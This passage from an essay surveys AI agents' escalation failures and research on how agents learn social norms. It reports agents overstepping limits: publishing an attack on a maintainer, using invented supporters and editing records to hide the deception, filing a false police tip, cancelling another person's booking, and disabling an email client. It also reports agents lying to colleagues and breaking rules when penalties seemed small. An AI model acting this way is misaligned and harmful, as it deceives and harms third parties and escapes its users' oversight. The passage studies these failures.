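The agent could have asked Shambaugh to explain, asked another maintainer to look at the code, or argued against the policy in the project's discussions. It gave him no notice, and it stood to gain only the acceptance of a minor speed improvement. It later published an apology but left the attack online. AI Weirdness, a blog about the oddities of machine learning, quotes Shambaugh's worry that a future employer's AI system might find the post and report that he is prejudiced.

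The person who ran the agent came forward anonymously some days later. Shambaugh published their account on his blog, The Shamblog, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator had told the agent, known as MJ Rathbun, to find and fix bugs in scientific software, submit the fixes and blog often about its work. They denied telling it to attack Shambaugh and said they hadn't read the post before it went up.

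By the operator's account, though, they had discouraged the agent from asking for guidance. When it told them about comments on its code, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The file that set its personality also contained the instruction "Don't stand down". After the agent reported the angry reaction to its post, the operator told it to act more professionally. They kept it running for six days after the attack.

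It is still uncertain how much of this the agent did on its own. Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that it wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a person was only pretending to be an agent. Activity records on The Shamblog show that the account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was running the account, but the operator could still have sent it an instruction. Nobody can verify the operator's version of events, and the operator, who is anonymous, has an obvious reason to play down their part.

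If the operator did order the attack, a person broke the norm and the agent followed the order. Shambaugh argues that this would be no more reassuring, because anyone could then produce a personal attack with little effort and without being traced. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and it stopped being active on GitHub, where it had submitted its code.

### Fake supporters and a false witness

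An agent in a British test invented people to pressure a maintainer. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave several of them a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents acted against real people and organisations on the internet in 10 of the 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model.

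In the most serious case, the agent submitted harmful code to a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Copying in other people adds pressure because they have their own opinions and reputations, but the agent had invented these supporters, so the maintainer was pressed with support that did not exist. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless, which made the dispute harder for others to judge.

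AISI had authorised the agents to solve the challenge, given them internet access to download tools, and switched off some safety filters to measure what the models could do. It had not told them to avoid deceiving people, because it was not clear that models with safety training needed to be told.

A mistake in the setup led some agents to believe that they couldn't solve the challenge within its limits. A human contractor in that position would normally tell the client. The mistake only partly explains the agents' behavior, because agents in other runs behaved the same way even though they had the instructions they needed.

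On 18 July 2026, ten days before AISI stopped its test, another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder to a website run by the Philadelphia police. It claimed to "recall seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes this as one of several cases in which Anthropic's models submitted forms or got round restrictions when they should not have.

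In this automated test, the model had to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but did not ban submitting forms.

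The model had no dispute with anyone, so it had no escalation steps to skip. It broke the more basic norm that people contact the police about a murder only if they know something about it. Someone who understands what a tip line is for knows not to fill it with invented sightings, even without a rule against it.

The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, almost twelve weeks later, and called the delay "unacceptable". ABC News also describes a separate incident in which a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped and handed over first, which was a clear failure of internal escalation.

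### Why agents do this

The most directly supported explanation is that agents keep pursuing a task when they should stop. AISI concluded that the agents in its test acted as they did to solve the challenge. Anthropic describes most of the behaviour in its report as "persistence", meaning Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given.

Some people argue that training rewards models for finishing tasks, so models learn to treat a person's refusal as another obstacle. This is plausible, but it remains conjecture as an explanation of these cases because none of the investigations compared models that differed only in how training had rewarded them.

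Persistence doesn't fit every case either. Nothing blocked the model that wrote to the Philadelphia police, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to "continue the mission" after reporting its $2 fee to the FBI. Case studies on Anthropic's alignment blog describe models acting on their own motives against the user's instructions, as well as agents altering records and coaching a person to act for them.

Another proposal, from AI Weirdness, is that agents have learned from so much fiction that they seize on details that could feed a plot, and so escalate when someone pushes back. Some of the Vending-Bench transcripts read like fiction. After deciding that its business had failed, Gemini 2.0 Flash started narrating its own despair in the third person.

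Anthropic holds a related view about tests in which its earlier models threatened blackmail. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company believes the behaviour came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. Anthropic also says it has removed the behaviour from newer models, but a developer can do that without having found the cause. The maintainer case may also have a more ordinary source, since people have written plenty of angry posts about rejected code. Attributing the behaviour to stories about evil AI is therefore also conjecture. A better test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with those stories and one without.

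Shambaugh points to the lack of consequences. He argues that reputation keeps people honest but can't restrain an agent that nobody can trace and anyone can copy. Whether this caused the attack is again conjecture. At most, it explains why nothing held the agent back, not why it attacked him.

Telling a model about the harm doesn't reliably restrain it either. Anthropic edited the transcript of a separate security test to make it clearer that the targets were real. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still took offensive actions.

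In all these cases, nobody was ready to answer a question. Vending-Bench had an automatic prompt in place of a user, MJ Rathbun's operator didn't want to hear from it, and the other agents were running in automated tests. It is unknown whether any of the agents would have asked if they could. But an agent that gets stuck and can't reach its user can only give up or press on.

### When to hand a decision back

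Researchers worked on this problem long before language models. In the early 2000s, members of a research group in the Electric Elves project at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute each had a software proxy called Friday that managed their meetings. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes how an early version went wrong. It had learned from each user's past choices when to act alone and when to ask, but if the user didn't answer a question in time, it acted anyway.

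One proxy cancelled its user's meeting with his division director because it had overgeneralised from a few examples. Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting after a question timed out. A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, following the rule it had learned without accounting for the nuisance to everyone else. A fourth volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give, again after a time-out.

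Two of these mistakes happened after the proxy's question had gone unanswered, so an agent that asks its user also needs a good plan for when no answer comes. The researchers propose a transfer-of-control strategy, which specifies who holds the decision, for how long, and what happens if they don't make it. Control can pass between agent and user several times. The agent can also give the user more time to answer, for example by telling the others that a meeting will start late.

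To choose a plan, the software weighs the quality of each party's decision against the cost of waiting for it. If someone makes a decision of quality *Q* after a wait of length *t*, its value is

*Q* − *W*(*t*),

where *W*(*t*) is the cost of the wait, including the cost to other people. The value of a plan is the average over all the ways it might turn out, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose the homeowner is due to meet Tom and the architect on site at three o'clock. At 2.20 the agent sees that the homeowner is still across town. Someone has to decide whether Tom and the architect should go ahead without the homeowner or call the meeting off. The homeowner's decision is worth 10 and the agent's is worth 6, because the homeowner knows what the meeting is for. The homeowner has a 50 per cent chance of answering in each ten-minute period. Waiting reduces the value of either decision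 by a total of 1 after ten minutes, 4 after twenty and 9 after thirty (the square of the number of periods), because Tom and the architect may set off for nothing. All these numbers are invented.

If the agent asks, waits ten minutes and then decides for itself, the expected value is 0.5 × (10 − 1) + 0.5 × (6 − 1) = 7. The same method gives the other values:

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Decide at once | 6 |
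| Ask, wait up to 10 minutes, then decide | 7 |
| Ask, wait up to 20 minutes, then decide | 6.5 |
| Ask, wait up to 30 minutes, then decide | 5.75 |
| Ask and wait for as long as it takes | 4 |

Asking is better than deciding at once, but only if the agent limits the wait. Waiting another period is worthwhile if the chance of an answer, multiplied by the gap in quality, is greater than the added harm from the delay. Here the expected gain is 0.5 × 4 = 2 per period. The harm is 1 for the first ten minutes and 3 for the next ten, so the agent should wait only the first ten minutes.

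A holding move is better still. Suppose that after ten minutes without an answer, the agent tells Tom and the architect that the meeting will start twenty minutes late. Sending the message subtracts 0.5 from the plan's value, but the loss from waiting then stops growing for twenty minutes, during which the homeowner has a 75 per cent chance of answering. From that point, the plan is worth 0.75 × 8.5 + 0.25 × 4.5 = 7.5. The whole plan is worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 7.5 = 8.25.

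The proxy that postponed a meeting almost 50 times relied on the same kind of move. Each delay may have seemed minor by itself, but the other people had to rearrange their day every time. A planner that adds up this disruption will soon stop postponing.

The same reasoning gives a very different answer for external escalation. Suppose the agent has asked the homeowner whether to complain to the architect about Tom. The homeowner's decision is again worth 10, but a complaint sent on the agent's own judgement is worth −20, since it could end the relationship. Waiting a day loses only 0.5. Even if the chance of an answer each day is 10 per cent, waiting another day gains an expected 0.1 × 30 = 3, six times the loss. If the homeowner never answers, the agent should do nothing, because a user's silence doesn't give it permission to make a threat.

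The quality scores are the weak point. The Elves repeatedly made a few kinds of decisions about meetings, so their designers could estimate how good those decisions were. A language model that writes to anyone about anything has to estimate its own competence each time.

### Asking and notifying in current agents

An agent that asks the user a question waits for an answer before continuing, while one that notifies the user says what it is doing and carries on. Agents in 2026 often fail to do either at the right time.

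*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week study in which twenty researchers tested agents that had their own email accounts and a chat channel to their owners. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. They answered routine emails themselves and passed unusual or suspicious ones to their owners, which is sensible. Every 30 minutes, the software was also meant to prompt each agent to report anything that needed attention and otherwise stay silent.

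Shapira and colleagues placed their agents at level 2 on a scale from 0 (no autonomy) to 5 (full autonomy). A level 2 agent can carry out well-defined parts of a task by itself. A level 3 agent also recognises when a situation is beyond its competence and hands control to a person before things go wrong.

Yet these agents constantly asked for detailed instructions, and one did so even after its owner had told it to act on its own. But in a conflict over confidential information, an agent that had no tool for deleting an email disabled its entire email client, without properly checking that the information was gone. An agent can therefore ask too often and still fail to ask when it matters. Faults in the scheduling software may explain some of the agents' dependence on people.

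An agent may also act when its user has only asked a question. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) recounts a widely reported case from August 2026 in which a man asked his agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent did so by cancelling another member's booking, and it couldn't undo the change. He hadn't asked it to do this, and the member who lost the place had no part in the conversation.

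Their own experiment put agents under pressure while ruling out internal escalation. Four employees of a simulated company each left an agent to arrange their task assignments and told it, "Do not wait for my approval". Alice and Carol privately refused to work with Bob, a colleague who had harassed them, but one of them had to be paired with him. When another agent kept asking for reasons, Alice's agent could lie, reveal her secret, refuse to explain, or give in and pair her with Bob.

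The main test ran seven openly available models ten times each, with two such agents per run. Of these 140 agents, 135 tried to keep their user away from Bob. Without being told to deceive anyone, 107 of the 135 gave false or misleading reasons, such as claiming that Alice was better suited to the other task. Most runs still ended without a workable assignment.

Alice could have settled in one line what her agent was allowed to say. But the instructions ruled out asking her, so the results don't show how many agents would have asked, or how much deception asking would have prevented. Users' instructions about confidentiality do make a difference. Without one, 71 per cent of the agents revealed that their user wanted to avoid Bob. A moderate instruction lowered this to 29 per cent, and a strong one to 1 per cent.

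Some evidence suggests that pausing to ask improves the work itself. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) let helper agents stop partway through a job and ask the agent in charge for a clearer goal or different tools. Across three benchmarks, this raised success by an average of 9.1 per cent relative to the best competing method. The agent in charge was another model, which answers immediately and doesn't get tired of questions, so the gain could be much smaller when an agent has to ask a busy homeowner.

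The format of those requests would also suit a human user. Each contains the current status, the change the helper wants and the evidence for it. For example, the homeowner could answer this message with one word: "Tom has missed two dates for the quote. May I tell him we're choosing a builder on the 20th? His last message is below."

The same paper includes a calculation relevant to how often an agent should notify the user. Suppose a problem is equally likely to arise at any point in a task of length *H*, and the user hears nothing until the end. The chance that the user learns of the problem within a time *d* of its arising is *d*/*H*, because only problems that arise in the last *d* of the task are reported soon enough. If the agent spends ten days chasing Tom and a misunderstanding has to be corrected within a day, a report at the end has only a 10 per cent chance of catching it in time.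 A short daily summary would always catch it in time, provided that the agent includes the problem and the homeowner reads it.

But users have limited patience. MJ Rathbun's operator received reports about comments on the agent's code and told it to stop asking. A homeowner who has to approve every reminder will soon do the same, or start approving messages without reading them. It makes sense to ask only before steps that add a new kind of pressure, and to leave reminders and routine questions for the daily summary. The homeowner can also set some of these limits in writing at the start. In Tom's case, the agent could then send its reminder and direct question without interrupting the homeowner, but would need the homeowner's answer before setting a deadline or writing to the architect.

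## How agents learn norms that nobody states

A homeowner can write down when the agent must ask before putting pressure on Tom Harris, but not everything that Tom and the architect expect. The agent has to know the rest already or pick it up from how people behave. According to *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026), software that handles norms should identify the relevant ones, detect when someone follows or breaks them, and decide whether to follow them itself. A delegated agent needs three separate abilities:

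- stating a norm when someone asks about it ("Is it rude to text a builder late at night?")
- noticing that the norm applies when nobody has asked, for example at 10.55 p.m. with an instruction to get a quote
- acting on it, by keeping the text until morning although the homeowner wants the quote soon.

An agent can manage the first, which is all an etiquette quiz measures, and fail at the other two. Only the last affects Tom.

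### Whether models only need a reminder

Language models are trained on many advice columns, style guides and complaints about rude emails. Reminding them of etiquette in the prompt is enough only if they have learned the relevant norms from this text, the reminder makes them identify the right one, and they then follow it.

*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on all three. The researchers had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro plan the actions of a simulated robot in 550 scenes. In each scene, the robot had an ordinary goal, such as crossing a road, that it could reach with or without breaking a norm. A picture of the scene showed what made the norm relevant, such as a marked crossing, but the instructions didn't mention it.

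The models reached the goal in 67.4 per cent of trials and followed the norm in 24.7 per cent. A broad reminder such as "traffic rules" raised compliance to 43.9 per cent, and stating the exact rule raised it to 63.8 per cent.

These results support the first premise. A broad reminder doesn't contain the rule, so the improvement must come from something the models already knew. Gemini 3 Pro followed the norm in 21.6 per cent of scenes without help, and in 67.1 per cent when the researchers described the relevant objects and where they were, without naming any norm. That is almost as high as the 70.4 per cent it reached when given the rule.

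Reminding a model of facts about the scene can help it notice the right norm more than general advice about manners does. When the researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro five general norms retrieved from a collection of 150,000 entries, its compliance barely changed, at 24.5 per cent, but facts about the scene did help it connect the norm to the scene. For an email agent, the equivalent would be a note that it is 10.55 p.m., that Tom starts work at seven and that the last reminder went out yesterday.

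The third premise is the weakest. Even when the prompt stated the exact rule, the models broke it in more than a third of trials. They never returned shared objects without a cue, and did so only half the time when told to. Zhao and colleagues found that as the cues became more explicit, failures to work out the norm fell from 47.3 to 12.5 per cent of trials, but cases in which the model gave up either the norm or the goal to achieve the other rose from 6.8 to 21.9 per cent.

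Some of the failures may come from misreading the picture, a problem that an agent reading email doesn't have. But models also break rules given to them in writing. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), twelve models acted as a purchasing assistant that had to buy toner. The prompt contained an environmental regulation on purchases above $1,000, and suppliers with the relevant certificate charged nearly twice as much as the others. Compliance ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 per cent, depending on the model. In 96 per cent of more than 6,000 violations, the model mentioned the regulation in its stated reasoning, so it had noticed the rule it broke.

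When researchers added to the prompt that an audit was unlikely and the fine small, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance with a plainly worded command fell from 100 to 34 per cent. They compare this to a study of a daycare centre where parents came late more often after a fine was introduced, because they treated it as a price. The command was a legal rule and the assistant had instructions to save money, so the percentages don't carry over to etiquette. Still, a developer who tells an agent that a late text "may lose some goodwill" could find that the agent decides getting a quote is worth the loss.

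### Hidden norms in group chats

The argument also assumes that the model could have read about the norm. Many norms exist only within one group, and reading would not teach a model that these particular colleagues answer yes/no questions with a bare "yes" or "no".

*LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, June 2026) tests whether models can pick up such norms from a conversation. The benchmark has 38 synthetic group chats, most set in workplaces. In each one, the members follow a hidden norm, such as naming a concrete risk before agreeing to a plan, or never apologising for an obvious mistake. Each chat has 20 to 34 messages and demonstrates the norm two or three times. The last message invites a reply that will either follow the norm or break it.

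Eight models wrote three replies to each chat under each of four prompts, and passed if at least two of the three followed the norm. The plain prompt only asked for the next message. A second told the model to reply only to the latest message, and a third to use the earlier chat to understand the group's tone and habits. The fourth added that there might be "a repeated local pattern or norm" in the conversation. Average accuracy was 33.2 per cent with the plain prompt, 32.6 and 32.2 per cent with the next two, and 46.1 per cent with the fourth. The average hides large differences between models:

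| Model | Plain prompt | Told that a norm might exist |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8% | 84.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.4% | 81.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.8% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 28.9% | 36.8% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 21.1% | 31.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 36.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 23.7% | 23.7% |

Without the top two models, the average rises only from about 30 to 34 per cent. With 38 chats, each one accounts for 2.6 percentage points, so GPT-5.5's gain amounts to one chat and Mistral's loss to four. The gains for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 are far too large to be due to chance in which chats the researchers chose.

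The low scores with the plain prompt partly reflect how the researchers selected the chats. They discarded any chat in which an earlier Gemini model already followed the norm without seeing it demonstrated, so the remaining chats are ones where a typical assistant's reply fails. Breaches would be rarer in ordinary chats, where the local norm often matches what a model does anyway. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also seems somewhat strict. It passed 29 of 100 sampled replies, while a human checker passed 38. It scored its own replies as well as other models', but rescoring everything with Claude Opus 4.8 did not change the overall pattern.

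During development, Winiarek and colleagues also tried a prompt that told models to find earlier messages resembling the last one and imitate the response. Accuracy could then get close to 100 per cent. The chats therefore contain enough information, and models can use it, but without such instructions most models don't treat the earlier messages as the pattern their own reply should follow.

This is the strongest case for the reminder argument, since one sentence that names no norm was nearly enough for two models to solve the task. But the sentence helped several other models little or not at all. A standing instruction to imitate the group would also be risky, because an agent could copy the bad habits in a group chat along with the norms.

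### When the group objects

In *LoSoNA* the conversation stops after the model's reply, so nobody can object to it. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026), an earlier benchmark released in May by two of the same researchers, lets the group react. It puts a model into a live chat with three or four characters played by Gemini 3 Flash. The characters follow a hidden norm and sanction the model when it breaks that norm. They may say openly what was wrong, make an indirect remark, mock the model's wording, react with an emoji such as rolling eyes, change the subject or ignore the message.

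The researchers ran 1,000 conversations with each of six models and measured how often each model made a repair within three turns of a sanction. A repair could be an apology, a retraction or just a change of style. Claude Opus 4.7 made a repair in 84.3 per cent of the conversations with a sanction, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 79.7 per cent. The other four, all with openly available weights, ranged from 71.9 per cent (Gemma 3-27B) to 57.6 per cent (Mistral Medium 3.1).

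Open criticism led to a repair 80.4 per cent of the time, compared with 61.4 per cent for mockery. The exact figures are uncertain, because the characters' reactions matched the intended type of sanction in only 71.6 per cent of conversations with a breach. But the difference makes sense, because mockery repeats the offender's own words, which a model can easily mistake for friendly banter.

A repair is also weaker evidence of learning than it sounds. In one conversation, engineers are fixing a fault, and the hidden norm is to answer factual questions in one line. Claude Opus 4.7 gives a long answer about a test environment, and a colleague moves on without acknowledging it. The model's next message is shorter, and the judge counts this as a repair. The message may be shorter because the model noticed the colleague's reaction or because it had less to report.

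Jacniacki and Bilski also used a second, more informative measure, checking whether models that had seen the norm more often before their first breach went on to break it less. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did, with moderate correlations of −0.33 and −0.24. For the other four models, the correlation was indistinguishable from zero. These results don't prove that the demonstrations caused the improvement, since a late first breach may just mean that the norm was easy. But an easy norm would probably have affected all six models, and only two show the pattern.

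The benchmark pairs each norm with its opposite, which reveals the models' defaults. Models complied 99.3 per cent of the time when the group used informal address and 64.3 per cent of the time when it used formal address. But in email, Nguyen and colleagues found that models lean heavily towards formality. So the default seems to depend on the medium, and in each medium it can override what the people there do.

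### An arbitrary rule that nobody explains

Even a hidden norm such as "answer briefly" is familiar from elsewhere, so a model may be recognising it and not learning it. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, published in October, removed this possibility by making up rules that no model could have met before. One is to write "drendal" in place of "and", and another is to include a right-pointing arrow in every message. The experiment works as follows:

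1. Three language-model agents answer a difficult multiple-choice question and give their reasoning. Two are established members of the community who know the rule. The third is a newcomer, a small model (Gemma 3 4B) that does not.
2. The agents then exchange messages for three rounds, and each can revise its answer after reading the others' reasoning.
3. If the newcomer's last message followed the rule, the members share their reasoning with it. If not, they reply only "No response."
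4. This continues for 50 questions. At first the newcomer mostly watches the members talk to each other, and later it mostly takes part.

The newcomer is weaker than the members, so it gets more questions right when it can read their reasoning. This gives it a practical reason to learn the rule, much as an agent has a reason to learn what gets a builder to reply.

A newcomer that simply remembered its last ten discussions almost never learned the rule, and its accuracy stayed below 30 per cent. This remained true when a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet, took its place. Wynn and colleagues then added what they call a normative module, a separate component that edits the newcomer's message before it goes out. They built four:

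| Module | How it works |
|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Reads conversations between members and rewrites the newcomer's message to match them, without formulating a rule |
| Infer + Edit | Writes down the rule in a sentence or two, then applies it |
| Contrastive | Compares messages that members accepted with messages that they refused, and looks for the difference |
| Theory of Mind | Keeps an estimate of what each member believes the rule to be, and revises it after every discussion |

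Direct Edit worked best, following the rule about 61 per cent of the time. Infer + Edit reached 63 per cent on Gemma 4 31B, but only 12 per cent on GPT-5 Nano and 6 per cent on Qwen3 8B, because an error in the description carries over to every message that follows. Rules that needed one small insertion were the easiest to follow, at 61 per cent on average. Rules that required a word to appear an exact number of times were followed 17 per cent of the time.

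The modules' instructions tell the model to look for a pattern or rule in the conversations, while the memory-only newcomer got no such hint. Part of the modules' advantage may therefore come from the hint itself, as it did for two models in *LoSoNA*.

### Copying habits along with the rule

The researchers next gave individual members habits that nobody enforced. One member might always include a star or use the word "side", while the actual rule was to include a lightning bolt. An attentive newcomer could tell the habit from the rule, because the other member left out the star and still got answers.

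The modules mostly could not separate the rule from the members' habits. The better a module followed the rule, the more habits it copied. The two that used members' reactions, Contrastive and Theory of Mind, copied somewhat fewer. In the lightning-bolt case, the Theory of Mind module inferred that every message had to contain the bolt, the star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". In another case, the rule was to include a star, but the Contrastive module inferred only that messages had to include "velmish".

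Copying everything is a reasonable strategy when it has no downside. Young children also copy an adult's pointless actions, apparently because they think that is how things are done. But Wynn and colleagues cite experiments in which children copied fewer of these actions once copying had a downside. To test whether the modules would also copy less, the researchers limited the newcomer to 200 words, told the modules about the limit, and gave the members habits that used many words, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet.

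Accuracy and rule-following both fell steeply for nearly every combination of module and model, and by more than half with Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the modules kept copying and ran out of room for the answer and the rule. This is the most likely explanation, since scores fell most for the modules that had copied most. But the researchers infer it from the falling scores, and long sonnets in the examples could also have made the rule harder to find.

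*NormGym*, a benchmark from November 2026, reached a different result on copying. Gillian Hadfield co-wrote both papers. In the benchmark, an agent moves around a simulated café or shop where an arbitrary rule applies to everyone, and a red cross appears over anyone who breaks it. The researchers took eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had learned perfectly and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit. The model still scored 100 per cent on six of the eight, and never mistook the habit for the rule.

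The two results are compatible. A red cross marks the exact move that broke the rule, whereas "No response." leaves the newcomer to guess which part of a long message was wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol is also a far stronger model than those in the modules, and the test used only rules it was already good at. Agents seem to copy indiscriminately when feedback is vague, and real people usually give vague feedback.

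### From invented rules to real etiquette

Researchers test agents on made-up rules, such as having to write "drendal". They do this because real communities also enforce arbitrary rules, like dress codes and greetings, and because an agent can follow a made-up rule only by learning it. In *NormGym*, Claude Opus 5 completed its task without breaking the rule in 55.3 per cent of tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44.0 per cent. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, its success rate rose to 90.7 per cent, so most of its failures came from not having learned the rule.

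Real etiquette is easier to learn than arbitrary rules in one respect, because much of it has a reason that an agent can reason from. An agent that knows Tom gets up at six can work out that a text at eleven at night is unwelcome without ever having offended him.

In other respects real etiquette is harder. The members in these experiments react at once, every time, and only to a breach, and they enforce one rule that never changes. Tom enforces several rules at once, tolerates most breaches, and may complain to the architect three weeks later. The experiments can't predict how often an agent will misjudge a real builder, because some of their simplifications make the task harder than it is in real life and others make it easier.

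They are most relevant to local conventions that an outsider couldn't derive, such as the waiting times that vary across the Linux kernel project. The tendency to copy habits probably applies here too. An agent that ends its messages with the architect's favourite emoji is only a little odd, but one that picks up the homeowner's sarcasm about late builders could do real damage. Winiarek and colleagues warn that agents better at inferring norms may also be more likely to mirror a group's harmful behaviour.

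### What each signal can teach

An agent working for the homeowner could learn from at least five kinds of signal:

| Signal | In the builder's case | What it can teach | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Old email threads with other tradespeople | What people usually do | Whether anyone would mind something else |
| User edits | The homeowner changes "Dear Mr Harris" to "Hi Tom" | What the user wants to send | Whether Tom minds, and who else it applies to |
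| Explicit correction | "Please don't text me after nine" | The rule itself | Exceptions, such as a burst pipe |
| Sanction | Tom's replies become curt | That something was wrong | Which part of which message |
| Silence | No reply | Very little by itself | Whether anything was wrong at all |

Agents can see many examples of how others behave, but the models in *NormGym* learned less from other agents' breaches than from their own, and hardly anything from watching agents comply. At one point GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must keep at least a certain distance from members of another group. It then watched others come closer 173 times without a sanction. One such case should have been enough to refute the belief, but the model gave it up only when it received a red cross for one of its own moves. The human participants more often reported learning from others, either only by watching them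 or by also making their own mistakes.

This weakness harms recipients, because an agent that learns from its own breaches has to offend someone first, while learning from old threads would annoy nobody.

User edits contain more detail than sanctions do, because they supply the wording the agent should have used. But they reflect the homeowner's preferences, which may not match what Tom expects. An explicit correction from Tom is the best signal, but recipients seldom give one.

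Sanctions fall in between. Suppose the agent sends Tom a reminder after one day, by text, at ten at night, with the phrase "as I already said", and he answers curtly. Any of these four features could be the cause. To find out from sanctions alone, the agent would have to change one feature at a time and see whether his replies become friendlier, which means sending several more messages that are probably wrong. Wynn and colleagues suggest that future systems should ask whether a message would have drawn the same reaction without a given feature. An agent can often answer that from existing threads. If the architect texts Tom at ten at night and gets a cheerful reply, the hour is probably not the problem.

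### Three explanations for silence

In *Reading the Room*, the members answer every message that follows the rule, so "No response." always means that the newcomer broke it. But Tom's silence can have several causes. He may be busy, in which case the agent should wait. He may not be interested in the job, and then the homeowner needs another builder. Or the last message may have annoyed him, and then the homeowner should perhaps phone him.

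A calculation with invented numbers shows how little the silence helps to choose between them. Before writing, the agent thinks that Tom will probably be busy (60 per cent), and less probably uninterested (30 per cent) or annoyed (10 per cent). It expects two days of silence with a probability of 70 per cent if he is busy, 80 per cent if he isn't interested and 90 per cent if he is annoyed. Multiplying each pair gives 0.42, 0.24 and 0.09, and dividing by their total of 0.75 gives the middle column:

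| Explanation | Before writing | After two days' silence | After Tom answers the architect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 60% | 56% | 20% |
| Not interested | 30% | 32% | 58% |
| Annoyed | 10% | 12% | 22% |

The silence barely changes the probabilities, because it is likely under all three explanations. The last column also takes into account that Tom replied to the architect about something else during the same two days. The agent gives this a 10 per cent chance if he is too busy for messages and 50 per cent otherwise. "Busy" then drops from the most likely explanation to the least likely. The agent still can't reliably tell whether Tom doesn't want the job or dislikes the agent's emails.

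Silence is therefore a dangerous training signal. An agent that treated every unanswered message as a punishment would learn that formality offends Tom if it happened to write formally during his holiday. But if it ignored silence, it would learn nothing from the many people who are offended and don't reply. The safest course is to look for other evidence when someone doesn't reply, and to leave the agent's beliefs about etiquette unchanged until it finds some.

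### Training on these signals

The most direct approach is to train the model. In *NormGym*, the researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the benchmark's 50 rules and tested it on the other 17. Training it both to choose permissible moves and to judge other agents' moves worked best, raising success from 0 to 13.7 per cent. Training it only to pick the right rule from a list raised success to 3.9 per cent. None of the training made the model noticeably better at learning from what others did. A larger model might gain more, but there is little sign so far that fine-tuning teaches the general skill of learning unstated norms.

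Training a second model to notice what matters has had better results. Zhao and colleagues trained a model with only two billion parameters to write a short note on the relevant details of a scene and the norm they suggest. With these notes, Gemini 3 Pro's compliance rose from 21.6 to 50.2 per cent, without any change to Gemini itself. A similar model could read a thread before the agent replies and note that Tom has asked for calls, not texts. However, the notes in the experiment identified the right norm 67.3 per cent of the time, and a confident wrong note could cause a breach that the agent would otherwise have avoided.

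Other methods learn from the user. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024) measures success by how much of each draft the user has to change, which should fall as the agent learns. In its email task, the agent has to discover how the right style depends on context, since a user may write differently to a friend than to a colleague. GPT-4 simulated the user. *PREDICT* (2024) infers a preference in words, splits it into parts and checks each part against several examples of what the user did. The modules in *Reading the Room* would have needed the same separate checks to tell the lightning bolt from the star.

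Long, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoubleAgents*, tried learning from edits with real users. Their system helps someone organise a seminar series by inviting speakers, chasing those who don't answer and filling the dates. It turns the organiser's changes into written policies, email templates and "stop hooks", which make the agent pause and ask. If a speaker wants to appear by video and no policy covers this, the system asks the organiser and stores the answer as a new policy. In a test with 100 replies from speakers, it correctly judged whether to ask for 93 per cent of them when it could consult worked examples and the existing policies, and for 79 per cent when it had neither.

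Ten people used the system on two consecutive days with simulated speakers. Their comfort with letting it draft emails rose from about 5.7 to 6.8 out of 7, and their comfort with letting it also send them rose from about 3 to 4.3. For emails that ask a speaker to clarify something, however, comfort with automatic sending did not change significantly. Two organisers then used the system for three real events, inviting 27 speakers and approving every action themselves. One of them kept adjusting how often it followed up and how formal it was, because real speakers did things that the simulated ones had not.

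Written policies have an advantage over anything stored in a model's weights because the organiser can read a bad one and delete it. But they are still written from the sender's point of view. One policy supplied with the system encourages organisers to press speakers for more dates, on the grounds that "They will probably reply more if you beg." Long and colleagues measured organisers' comfort with the emails but not speakers'.

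## Testing norms that differ between cultures

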